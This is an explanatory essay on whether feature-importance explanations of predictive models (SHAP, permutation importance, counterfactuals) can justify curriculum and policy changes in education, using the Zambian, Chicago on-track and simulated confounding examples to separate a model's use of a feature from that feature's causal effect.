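# Can Explanations of Predictive Models Guide Curriculum and Policy Changes?

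## What a model explanation says and what a decision needs

Schools and universities use predictive models to estimate which current students will fail a course or drop out. A predictive model is a rule learned from the records of past students and applied to known facts about a current one, called features, such as a quiz score, a count of absences or a source of funding. Because the rule in a modern model is often too complicated for a person to read, researchers add an explanation, usually a list that ranks the features by how much the predictions depend on them. Course teams, deans and ministries now receive such lists, often with advice attached, but whether the lists can justify changing a course or policy is in dispute.

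Computer Systems and Architecture, a compulsory first-year course at the University of Zambia, had an average failure rate of 39.7% over four cohorts. In *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 284 of its students and ranked the predictors of failure. The top predictor was a weighted average of the first three quizzes and the first test. The second was the same average combined with a marker for any activity on Moodle, the course's online learning platform. Paying their own fees, taking a heavy course load and belonging to a cohort disrupted by COVID-19 also raised students' predicted risk.

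The team must now decide what to change. It could rewrite the early quizzes, require students to log in to Moodle, cap the course load, or ask the university for bursaries. The list gives some support for each proposal, but the team needs more information to justify any of them.

### How researchers train, test and explain a model

A flexible model can closely fit the students it was trained on and still predict poorly for new ones, so researchers hold some records back for testing. Phiri and colleagues kept 30% of the students for a final test and used five-fold cross-validation on the other 70%. They split this data into five parts, fitted the model on four, checked it on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the check. Of the seven kinds of model they compared, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, did best on the held-out students.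 It classified 74.7% of them correctly. It flagged 87% of the students who went on to fail and 41% of those who passed.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that an interpretation can only be as good as the model under it. Phiri and colleagues computed the Zambian ranking on XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and not on the logistic regression they recommend for use. XGBoost was right about 58.7% of the held-out students. Since about 65% of all the students in the data passed, predicting a pass for everyone would probably have been more accurate. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because the training data had been rebalanced to give failing students more weight, and XGBoost did order students by risk better than chance. Still, the team has a ranking that describes a weaker model than the one that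 would flag its students. The ranking also includes course load, which is not among the features chosen for the final models.

Three kinds of explanation are common in education, and each has its own procedure.

**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's overall accuracy depends on each feature. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual for the programming library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The analyst first measures the model's accuracy on a set of records, preferably ones not used to train it. The analyst then shuffles one column, such as homework score, so that each student receives another student's score while everything else stays the same, and measures accuracy again. The feature's importance is the average loss of accuracy over several shuffles. If accuracy falls from 75% to an average of 68%, the importance of homework score is 0.07.

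Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the same idea as the ratio of the model's expected error with the column scrambled to its expected error with the column intact. A ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. They also point out that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Two competent analysts with the same student records could therefore give the course team different lists of important features.

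A feature can also score high without being something a person could act on. In *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of engineering students, an indicator of dropout itself ranks first in permutation importance, and columns of student identifiers rank 12th and 15th.

**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains one prediction at a time. It takes the distance between the model's average prediction and its prediction for a particular student, and divides that distance among the features. The rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time, note how far the prediction moves as each arrives, and average over every order in which they could arrive. For feature *i* among *d* features,

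$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when the model has only the features in *S*. The fraction is a weight, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when features arrive in random order.

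To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model predicts a student's probability of passing from two features, homework score and attendance record, and its average prediction is 0.67. For one student, the model predicts 0.50 from the homework score alone, 0.60 from the attendance record alone, and 0.45 from both.

| Order of arrival | Change due to homework | Change due to attendance |
|---|---|---|
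| Homework first | 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Attendance first | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The two values sum to −0.22, the change from 0.67 to 0.45. The model needs both features as input, so predicting from homework alone requires choosing how to handle the missing feature, and versions of SHAP do this differently when features are correlated. The −0.16 is a share of the gap between two model outputs, so it would be a mistake to tell this student that good homework would add sixteen points to the chance of passing.

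To summarise a whole model with SHAP, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values for each feature over many students. A summary plot shows the individual values with their signs. In the plot in *What If I Had Participated?* (2026), a study of the German Physics Olympiad, each row is a feature and each dot is a participant. The dot's position shows how much the feature raised or lowered that participant's predicted chance of getting past the first round. Having skipped a school year added roughly 0.05 to 0.07 to that chance, but only about 6% of participants had skipped one, so the estimate is based on few people.

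It is risky to draw conclusions about a single student from a summary of many, or about the many from a single student. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track what a student has learned, notes of its own results that a ranking that stays the same across different samples of students does not guarantee a reliable explanation for any one of them.

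A **counterfactual explanation** is a small change to the inputs that would change the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The analyst chooses a target prediction, searches for the nearest inputs that would produce it, and reports how they differ from the original inputs. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours explanations that alter only one or two features.

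Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the American entrance exam. For one student with an LSAT of 28.0, the explanation was that the predicted grade would be average if the student had an LSAT of 33.5 and were white. This is valuable evidence that the model treats students differently by race, but it is useless as advice because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, the method uses no causal model and treats the features as independent of one another. Readers may overlook that limitation. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, found that people who received such explanations became more inclined to see the features as causes in the real world.

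### Use, association and effect

Suppose a course team has a model explanation that ranks attendance high. The team might want to know whether the model used attendance, whether students who attend more also pass more, or whether more students would pass if the university got them to attend. These are separate questions, and explanation methods address only the first.

The question about association is about students, not the model. Its answer is E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y among students whose feature X happens to have the value x. The question about effect is about students under changed conditions, and its answer is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set the feature to x for every student and let everything else respond. A causal effect is the difference between two such averages for different values of x. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea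 Pearl.

A made-up course shows how far the two expressions can differ. Half of its students hold a paid job. Among those without a job, 80% attend regularly and 80% pass. Among those with a job, 20% attend regularly and 40% pass. Within each group, attendance makes no difference to passing. Across both groups, however, 72% of regular attenders pass, against 48% of the rest, so E[Y | X = attends] is 0.72. If the university makes attendance compulsory and students' jobs stay the same, the overall pass rate remains 60%, so E[Y | do(X = attends)] is 0.60. A model with no record of students' jobs would rank attendance highly, which is appropriate for prediction.

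Paid work is a **confounder** in this example, a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome, so they move together without one causing the other. Lockdown disruption may be a real confounder in the Zambian data. Between the 2018/19 and 2019/20 cohorts, the average on the sixth quiz, which fell in the lockdown period, dropped from 80.0 to 15.4, and the average on the final exam dropped from 56.5 to 38.6. Across the pooled cohorts, low quiz marks and failed exams presumably go together in part because the disruption lowered both. Phiri and colleagues gave their models a marker for the affected cohorts, but they list unmeasured confounders from those years among the study's limitations.

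A **mediator** lies on the causal path between an earlier feature and the outcome. In surveys and focus groups, students on the Zambian course named motivation as a major influence on their results, yet adding their written answers about motivation barely changed the quality of the predictions. Phiri and colleagues suggest that motivated students may do better on the early quizzes, so adding motivation to a model that already includes quiz scores improves its predictions little. The quizzes would then be the mediator, and motivation would rank low even if raising it helped many students. The researchers also suggest that the self-reports may be unreliable, and they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A feature's rank alone is therefore not a good reason to start or drop a programme.

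A **proxy** is a feature that stands in for something the records do not contain. Phiri and colleagues included sponsorship as a proxy for a student's financial resources. If money itself matters, a bursary may help a self-sponsored student, but changing only the sponsorship record will not. Proxies can dominate a ranking of feature importance. In *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline* (2026), students' own confidence accounts for 60.8% of the SHAP importance in a model that predicts correct answers. This is most likely because students who know the material also feel sure of it. If so, a campaign to raise confidence would not change their answers.

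A model can use a feature that has no effect on the outcome as much as one that does. Molnar and colleagues generated a dataset with known causes, in which three of the five features do not cause the outcome. A linear model fitted to the data gave all five features coefficients of nearly the same size.

### What different decisions require

A feature is a lever if a decision maker can change it and the change alters the outcome. The order of courses in a degree can therefore be a lever for a faculty board but not for a tutor, who cannot change it. The information people need before they act also depends on who is deciding.

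| Needed | Helping one student | Redesigning a course | Changing an institution's or a state's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Does this kind of help work for students like this one? | Does the new design raise results across the class? | Do results improve once schools, staff and families have adjusted? |
| Cost | Staff time, including time spent on false alarms | Preparation, and whatever the new material displaces | Public money, and what else it could have bought |
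| Who benefits | The student, if the need is real | Perhaps some students at the expense of others | Which schools and groups gain, and which lose |
| Can it be changed? | By the student or a tutor, within weeks | By the teaching team, before the next intake | By law, budget or regulation, over years |

Helping one student depends less on an explanation than changing a curriculum or policy does. An early warning system, which flags at-risk students so that staff can help them, mainly has to flag the right people. If the error rates of the Zambian model held for all 284 students, it would flag about 85 of the 98 who failed and about 76 of the 186 who passed. Phiri and colleagues consider a false alarm a minor problem, since it only means extra support for someone who would have passed anyway. That is reasonable for an email but less so for a weekly hour with a tutor. Choosing the kind of help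 is harder, and a general ranking of features is a poor guide to it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that feature importance is a statistic about a population, whereas the action affects a particular person.

Course redesign affects all students, including those who were doing well. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout in engineering, found that early grades and failure in certain bottleneck courses were among the strongest predictors. A department might respond by making a bottleneck course easier, moving it to a later semester, or adding tutorials. It might also conclude that students fail the course because they left school weak in mathematics. All four responses fit the ranking of predictors equally well, but they would cost different amounts and help different students.

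Tertulino and Alencar (2025), in *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance*, trained a model on 6.48 million student records from Brazil's national school assessment. The strongest predictor was the average socioeconomic level of a student's school. They call socioeconomic disparities between schools "a critical lever" and recommend that funding formulas send more money and better-qualified teachers to poorer schools. There may be good grounds for that policy. But an education ministry controls budgets and teacher postings rather than the socioeconomic level of a school's families, and the importance of that level in the model does not measure the effect of changing budgets or postings.

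Tertulino and Alencar also suggest that a government could judge a national teacher training programme by whether teacher-related features gain SHAP importance in later years. But if the programme reached every school and worked equally well in all of them, teachers' training would differ less between schools. Training would then be less useful for the model's predictions, and its SHAP importance could fall even though pupils learned more.

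Researchers disagree about how far a ranked list of factors can support these decisions. Tertulino and Alencar's recommendations reflect the view that an accurate, well-explained model can show decision makers which factors deserve attention, and that they can change courses and policies accordingly. Others hold that only evidence about causes justifies a change. They draw on the argument, reported in *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), that importance rankings do not identify causal leverage points. A third view is that schools should use predictions to decide which students to help, but should not use the model to explain why students fail.

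## The case that explanations can guide changes to courses and policies

A tutor who learns from an early warning system that a student has a 27% chance of graduating still does not know whether the student needs help with mathematics or money. This problem motivates researchers who build explainable models for education. They argue that if a model predicts well, staff can use the features behind a prediction to decide where to look first. Schools can often act on these features, such as missed classes or weak algebra.

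Roderick, Kelley-Kemple and colleagues (2021) note in *The Preventable Failure*, a study of Chicago's high schools, that research on dropout long concentrated on families, neighbourhoods and the years before high school. High schools cannot change any of these, so the older research was less useful to them.

Schools also have to act before the evidence is complete. A trial of a new first-year program in high school takes about four years to produce graduation results, and by then the students who prompted it have left. Leaving the program unchanged is also a decision, and usually no experiment supports it either. On this view, a ranking of features from a school's own records is a better guide than habit, as long as staff check afterwards whether the change worked.

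### From an explanation to an action

Researchers at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics trained a model to predict graduation from what the university knew at enrolment, mainly school grades, scores on the school-leaving exam and years since leaving school. They fitted it to 6,398 students who enrolled between 2013 and 2016 and tested it on 2,110 who enrolled in 2017. Given one student who graduated and one who dropped out, the model rated the graduate higher about 77% of the time.

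The researchers then used SHAP to explain single predictions. The average predicted chance of graduating was 0.67, and one student's was 0.27. A four-year gap since school, a low mathematics score and low school grades accounted for most of the difference, and the researchers recommend remedial teaching and a course on how to succeed at university. Another student's prediction equalled the average, but his mathematics score lowered it more than any other feature, so they would offer him remedial mathematics. They would show students which skills to improve but not the probability itself, because a first-year student who hears that he will probably drop out may give up.

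Nobody can change an old exam score, so the advice assumes that the score measures a skill the degree requires and that remedial teaching can supply it. That is reasonable for mathematics at a technical university. But the same model generally lowered its predictions for students with higher foreign-language scores, and the researchers do not suggest that applicants study languages less. People rely on their knowledge of teaching as much as on the SHAP values when they decide which features to turn into advice.

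Researchers at the United Arab Emirates University had three instructors draw up a table in advance for a programming course called Algorithms & Problem Solving. The table links each assessment to the topics it tests and to the course's learning outcomes, which state what students should be able to do by the end. It also lists remedial actions for each assessment. A rule raises a flag when a student's performance drops below 70%, and a model combines the flags with the marks so far to predict whether the student will finish below 70%. A student at risk would then receive the actions listed for the relevant assessment. A course team could also use the table to decide which learning outcome to teach differently if half the class is flagged at the same quiz.

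The same researchers explained individual predictions in a course on object-oriented programming. The model gave one student a 90% chance of failing. The student's record of repeating a programming course accounted for 45% of that score. A low mark on the first quiz accounted for 20%, and was the only one of the two factors that pointed to material an instructor could teach again.

The team supports the framework by reporting a correlation of −0.735 between the number of actions the framework triggered for a student and the student's final grade. This is weak evidence because low marks both trigger the actions and lower the final grade, so the correlation would appear even if every action were useless. The team left trials in live courses to future work.

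### Screening options for public policy

*Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (Liu and Yu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to government. Scholars have proposed dozens of factors to explain why a policy innovation spreads from one government to another, but officials want to know which few matter most. Liu and Yu propose putting the rival factors into one model, checking that it predicts cases it has not seen, and keeping the factors with the highest importance. They add that researchers should choose features on theoretical or causal grounds, not because the data are available, a rule that would have kept student identifiers out of the engineering dropout model.

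Liu and Yu argue that a real cause should help to predict its outcome, so a causal claim should first pass this test. Passing does not prove causation, so researchers must then examine the claim with conventional causal methods. The test is fairer to a whole theory than to a single feature, which can rank low because the model also contains a mediator. This may be why motivation ranked low in Zambia.

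Han (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, applies SHAP to a spending decision. In 2021 the United States set aside about $65 billion for broadband. Han modelled how far home subscriptions fall below the national median in each of 83,359 census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas), then grouped the tracts by their SHAP values. In 21,116 mostly urban tracts, low income and little education contributed most to the predicted gap, and Han suggests investigating subsidies and digital skills training. In another 12,826 tracts, nearly all rural, rurality and age contributed most, and Han suggests looking at network construction together with training suited to older people.

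The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations added to a finished model are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Han replies that SHAP is faithful enough for aggregate screening, where its mathematical guarantees hold and the results only direct further investigation. Han also cautions that the results should not be read as causal, concedes that SHAP could divide the credit among income, poverty and education differently, and calls for pilot programmes before anyone relies on the suggested remedies.

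The tenth of tracts with the largest predicted gaps contains 38.0% of the national shortfall in subscriptions, against 35.2% for the tenth with the lowest incomes. That gain of 2.8 percentage points comes from the predictions and would be the same without SHAP. Since the census survey already reports subscriptions for every tract, Han rests the case mainly on the explanations. These are of limited use for rural tracts because the model has no data on where networks exist. Rurality may stand for difficult terrain, high building costs or a lack of competing providers, so an official would learn little from the SHAP values about whether to build a network or teach people to use one.

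### Chicago's on-track indicator

The best real example of this approach comes from Chicago, where researchers found a strong predictor of graduation that high schools could influence, and the schools set out to change it. This work used neither machine learning nor SHAP.

The predictor classifies students as on track at the end of ninth grade, the first year of high school, if they have earned five full-year credits and failed no more than one semester of a core subject (English, mathematics, science or social studies). The University of Chicago's Consortium on School Research developed it in 1999. Allensworth and Easton (2005), in *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation*, then followed the students who had entered high school that year. Of those on track after ninth grade, 81% graduated within four years, compared with 22% of the rest. Among students in the same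 school with similar earlier test scores, age, race, gender and economic status, the gap was still 55 percentage points. Among students who entered the next year, those with top-quarter test scores who fell off track graduated less often (37%) than those with bottom-quarter scores who stayed on track (68%).

Other measures would have predicted graduation about as well. Credits and grade averages each had a correlation of 0.61 with graduation, and the correlation for absences was −0.51. The Consortium chose credits and failed courses because they were relevant to the district's rules for moving students up a grade. The indicator is also directly connected to graduation, which required 24 credits, including specific core courses.

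Schools seemed able to influence the indicator, too. Across the middle three-quarters of schools, the on-track rate for a student of typical background ranged from 56% to 75%. Allensworth and Easton thought course performance might be "a manageable place on which to focus attention" in a problem with many causes. They were reluctant to use race or family to profile students likely to fail. They also acknowledged that their data were correlational, and that for some students, failing a course might only be a sign that they had already given up on school.

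Publishing the rate was not enough to change it. The district began holding schools accountable for the rate in the early 2000s, but it barely moved before 2007. In 2005, principals told the researchers that they lacked the information to understand dropout in their schools or design a response. They had a number but not the reasons behind it, which fits the complaint about bare risk scores.

In *What Matters for Staying On-track and Graduating in Chicago Public High Schools*, Allensworth and Easton (2007) found that attendance and studying in ninth grade predicted dropout better than earlier test scores did. A later brief, To&Through's *Freshman OnTrack*, likewise attributes most failed courses to missed classes, too little studying and missing homework rather than to a lack of ability.

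The district wrote to the parents of all 30,000 incoming ninth-graders. It also gave schools a watch list of new students at risk, monthly reports on those in difficulty, and a spring list of those who needed to make up credits. Principals decided how to respond. Staff worked to get students to class on time, collect homework and arrange extra help.

Between 2007 and 2017, the share of ninth-graders on track rose from 58% to 89%. The share of students graduating within five years rose by 19 percentage points to 78% between 2011 and 2017. The two increases cover partly different students, because those who graduated in 2017 had started high school several years earlier. Schools that had been doing worst improved most. In the quarter of schools with the lowest on-track rates in 2005, the rate rose from 45% to 78% by 2013.

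### What the rise in graduation shows

Critics had predicted that the gains would fade, arguing that if students fail in ninth grade because they have already lost interest in school, helping them through that year only postpones the failure. Roderick and colleagues tested this prediction at schools where the on-track rate had jumped suddenly, by comparing the students who entered in 2007 with the average of three earlier entering classes.

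At Kenwood Academy, the on-track rate rose by 14 percentage points. The new intake was still 12 points ahead at the end of tenth grade and 13 points ahead at the end of eleventh, and its graduation rate was 8 points higher. That increase matches the earlier association between being on track and graduating almost exactly. In previous intakes, 82% of on-track students and 26% of off-track students graduated, a difference of 56 points. Moving 14 in every hundred students from off track to on track should therefore add about 8 graduates (14 × 0.56).

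Benito Juarez Community Academy is harder to interpret. Its ninth-grade on-track rate rose by 10 points, but the school also invested in evening, summer and after-school classes where students could retake failed courses. Graduation rose from 17% to 37% among students who had been off track in ninth grade, and from 76% to 86% among those who had been on track. These figures imply that overall graduation rose by about 20 points. If the graduation rate within each group had stayed the same, the rise in the on-track rate would have added about six points.

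A before-and-after comparison can show that gains lasted and that they began when schools changed what they did, but not what the same students would have done otherwise. Graduation rates were rising across the country, though the district reported that Chicago's rose more than three times as fast. An earlier Consortium analysis found that the achievement of incoming students had levelled off after 2007, and that neither new schools nor new ways of counting students explained the improvement. But a school that raises its on-track rate by 10 points in a year may also have a new principal or better teachers, who would help students in other ways. The Consortium was also evaluating an indicator that it had invented and helped schools to use.

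The most serious alternative explanation is that teachers graded more easily. The district judged schools by their on-track rates, and a teacher can put a student on track by changing an F to a D. Allensworth and Easton had warned against this in 2005 because an undeserved pass may teach a student that little effort is needed. If only ninth-grade teachers had relaxed their standards, the additional on-track students should have struggled in tenth grade, but most of those at Kenwood did not. However, if teachers in every grade relaxed their standards, both on-track and graduation rates would rise without any gain in learning, because students earn a diploma by passing courses.

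Settling the matter requires a measure that the schools' own teachers do not grade. To&Through reports that the average score on the ACT, a college entrance test, rose from 17.6 to 18.9 between 2006 and 2015, although some educators had expected it to fall as weaker students took the test. This is evidence against a general collapse of standards, but a citywide average cannot show how much the students who narrowly passed had learned.

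Roderick and colleagues also say they cannot tell which part of the effort mattered most. Another district could adopt Chicago's target but would not know which of Chicago's measures to copy.

### What this view has to assume

The argument from Chicago extends to feature rankings in general only if important features can be changed fairly often. The record so far is mixed. A course team in Zambia can rewrite a quiz or cap the course load, but it cannot undo a lockdown, and no university can change how long ago a student left school. Staff can still respond to a fixed feature if they know what need it indicates.

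The features must also stay important until the change reaches students. A department may spend two years rewriting a module, and the students who take the new version will not be the ones in the data. In Chicago, the link between being on track and graduating was about equally strong in every school but one. A feature ranking from a complex model may be less dependable, since explanation methods can disagree about the same model and a feature's importance can shift between cohorts.

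Finally, the features must be close enough to causes that acting on them works better than guessing. Course credits meet this condition unusually well because the district requires them for graduation, while a count of logins has no such connection to the outcome. How close the features must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A phone call to a student who has missed a week of classes is worth making even with a modest chance of success, but a change to the curriculum needs a better chance. In 2003, Chicago required ninth-graders with weak mathematics scores to take a second mathematics course. This gave them more core courses that they could fail, and Allensworth and Easton attribute most of that year's drop in the on-track rate, from 62% to 58%, to the new requirement.

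## The case that only evidence about causes justifies a change

A school cannot tell from how well a model predicts whether any of its features is close to a cause. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, therefore reject the idea that an important feature is a reasonable place to start when choosing what to change. In their view, even if a model predicts perfectly, acting on its most important feature may be useless or harmful. More records of the same kind would not help, because the mistake is treating an association as an effect.

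### Homework and preparation

Suppose students start a course with different amounts of preparation, *U*, which nobody records. Each student's homework score *H* is preparation plus noise, such as luck or a bad week. Preparation and noise are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The exam score depends on preparation and, slightly, on the homework itself:

$$Y = U + 0.1H + \text{noise}$$

If the course team raises a student's homework score by one point, perhaps by setting aside class time for homework, the student's preparation doesn't change and the exam score rises by 0.1 points.

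An analyst who has only the homework scores fits the straight line that best predicts the exam. Its slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H,U)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)} + 0.1 = \frac{1}{1+1} + 0.1 = 0.6$$

The noise in homework is unrelated to preparation, so the covariance of homework and preparation equals the variance of preparation, which is 1. The variance of homework is 2, so students who score one point higher on homework are on average half a point better prepared. Each point of preparation adds one point to the exam score, which makes the bias 0.5. A larger class would only let the analyst estimate the 0.6 more precisely.

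SHAP would describe this model correctly. Because the model is a straight line with one feature, the SHAP value is the slope times the student's difference from the average, so a student whose homework score is two points below average gets a value of −1.2. But raising that student's homework score to the average would add only 0.2 to the exam score.

A model that predicts better can give a worse estimate of homework's effect. If homework measured preparation exactly and the exam had no noise, every exam score would equal 1.1*H*. The model would predict every score correctly, but its slope would be eleven times the actual effect of 0.1. If extra homework instead displaced revision, so that each point lowered the exam score by 0.1, the model would still predict perfectly, with a slope of 0.9. A team that increased homework because of that positive slope would lower exam scores.

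Recording preparation solves the problem in the noisy version of the course, where a model with both homework and preparation gives homework its true weight of 0.1. An imperfect record helps less. If the university instead has an entry test that equals preparation plus noise of variance 1, homework and the test are equally good signs of preparation. The model then uses both, and the slope for homework falls only from 0.6 to 0.43.

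### A simulated subscription business

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show the same problem in a model with many features. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, co-wrote the article, and it appears in SHAP's documentation. The researchers simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained XGBoost to predict renewals from eight features. SHAP ranked discount size, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported as the top three, and a manager who acted on any of them would have made a mistake.

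In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly lowers the chance of it. Bug reports still appear to help renewal because customers who need the product are more likely to renew, and they also use it more, run into more bugs, and report a larger share of them. The model's data doesn't include need, so bug reports partly act as a proxy for it.

Discounts appear to reduce renewals because salespeople offer the largest ones to customers who seem least interested, and many of those customers leave anyway. Among customers with equal need, a larger discount slightly raises the chance of renewal, so the company would lose some renewals if it withdrew the discounts.

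Advertising ranks high although its weight in the simulation's equation for renewal is zero. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or have recently had an upgrade, and usage and upgrades both raise renewal. The model's data include all of this, so the error does not come from a missing variable. But XGBoost tends towards simple models, and the one advertising column summarises two causes. Dillon and colleagues consider this error harder to notice than the one about bugs, because an engineer would object to a plan to add bugs, but few people would be surprised to hear that advertising works. A school that invites its strongest students to a revision club could easily make the same mistake by crediting the club with their results.

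The model estimates the effect of **the regional economy** on renewal correctly. The simulation draws the economy at random for each customer, independently of everything else, so its association with renewal reflects only its causal effect.

Dillon and colleagues derive two conditions from this contrast. For a feature's role in a predictive model to match its effect, the feature must be independent of both the other features in the model and any unrecorded confounders. An analyst can check the first condition in the data, but checking the second, which is easy to overlook, requires knowing how the business or school works. Discounts and bug reports are fairly independent of the other recorded features, so they would largely pass the first check.

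Few features of student life meet both conditions unless someone assigns them at random, as when a university uses a lottery to allocate students to morning or afternoon tutorials. Even then, only the slope in the SHAP plot matches the effect. The feature's rank also depends on how much the feature varies, so an intervention with a large effect would rank low if nearly every student already received it.

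### Double machine learning

When the data include the confounders, analysts can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders, meaning features that advertising does not itself affect.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and estimate how far the leftover variation in advertising predicts the leftover variation in renewal.

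The homework example shows why this works. If the university has recorded preparation, the best prediction of a student's homework score is *U*, which leaves the noise in homework. The best prediction of the exam score is 1.1*U*, which leaves 0.1 times the noise in homework, plus the noise in the exam. The slope between these leftovers is 0.1, the true effect. The method needs some leftover variation in homework, because if homework matched preparation exactly, no analysis of these records could separate their effects.

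The method found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85), which the company could have learned from the data it already had. If advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 85% of the time.

For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, so it got the sign wrong, as the predictive model had. It can adjust only for what the company has recorded, which does not include need. Dillon and colleagues conclude that in such cases only some form of randomisation can help, such as an experiment or a rule with a sharp cut-off. If a university sends everyone below 50% to a remedial class, the students who scored 49% and 51% differ little except in whether they took the class.

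### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for every feature in the records can create new errors. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2022), in *Causal Inference and Bias in Learning Analytics*, recommend that education researchers first draw a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. They use these diagrams to identify three errors that published research on student data may contain. Confounding bias comes from leaving out a common cause, as in the homework example. Overcontrol bias comes from adjusting for a mediator. Collider bias comes from adjusting for a common effect of two variables, or from studying only people selected by that effect. Cohausz, in *Thinking Causally in EDM*, notes that researchers who mine educational data often do not know these diagrams well.

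The subscription model contains an example of overcontrol. Sales calls raise renewal partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. Because the model includes both features, it splits the effect between them and underestimates the effect of sales calls. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its estimate came closer to the true effect.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation that contains all three errors. They trained XGBoost to predict kidney disease in 20,000 simulated hospital patients. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model ranked the sick patient higher 80% of the time. SHAP ranked insulin prescriptions as the most important predictor. Insulin has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation, but diabetes, which the data do not include, causes both insulin prescriptions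 and kidney disease. Smoking is a real cause, but SHAP ranked it last because it acts through high blood pressure, which was already one of the model's inputs.

Age had the wrong sign, even though growing older raises the risk of kidney disease in the simulation. Growing older also puts people in hospital for other reasons, so a young patient in hospital is more likely than an old one to be there because of kidney disease. Universities have a similar problem because they hold records only for the students they admitted. If a university accepts people for high grades or a strong interview, admitted students with low grades will mostly have interviewed well, and grades may look less important than they are.

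A doctor who acted on the top feature would take patients off insulin, which would probably make them sicker. Carriero and colleagues add that a simpler, more readable model would not be safer. In an ordinary regression, too, the assumptions behind a causal reading usually hold for at most one variable. This is especially serious for ranked lists. If motivation in the Zambian course has its effect through the early quizzes, an analyst should adjust for motivation to estimate the effect of the quizzes, but leave the quizzes out to estimate the full effect of motivation. A single model cannot do both, so the two scores in its ranking do not measure the same kind of effect.

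### When the model includes every cause

A ranking could mislead even if the records were complete. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) proves this with an example in which the model has every common cause. The outcome, T, is the sum of three independent factors, A, B and C, plus some noise. Another variable, S, is the sum of the same three factors plus separate noise. S neither causes T nor results from it. The factors might be prior knowledge, study time and health, with T the exam score in one course and S the exam score in another.

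Ma and Tourani measure how much of the variation in T each group of features can explain, then use the Shapley formula to divide the total among the features.

| Features available | Share of variation in T explained |
|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1/4 |
| S alone | 9/16 |
| A, B and C | 3/4 |
| A, B, C and S | 3/4 |

S adds nothing to the prediction once the three causes are included, but when it is added early, it serves as a proxy for all three. Its value is therefore 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each real cause. This result depends on scoring every group of features by the best prediction it allows. Some versions of SHAP instead feed altered inputs to a single trained model, and they would give S a value of zero if that model had learned the true equation.

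Ma and Tourani also prove that a mediator always has a larger Shapley value than an earlier cause if the mediator contains all of the cause's information about the outcome, but the cause does not contain all of the mediator's.

The example with S proves that a ranking can be wrong, but not that rankings often are. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) provides some evidence of how often this happens. The researchers generated 81 datasets from known equations and trained the best model they could find on each. They explained the models with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case. They then checked against the equations whether the explanations gave the correct direction of each feature's effect and ranked the features in the correct order.

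On average, both methods did well, SHAP better than LIME, but the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst cases, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5, and a user would have had no obvious warning. High accuracy was not enough to prevent this. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th across ten models of nearly equal accuracy.

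Comparing several accurate models is a useful check, since rankings were closer to the truth where the models agreed (a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP). But agreement does not protect against confounding. In the homework example, every good model would give the same slope of 0.6. Apart from noise, the study's simulated outcomes also depended only on features the models had. School records leave out far more of what affects outcomes, so the good average results probably overstate how well explanations would work on those records.

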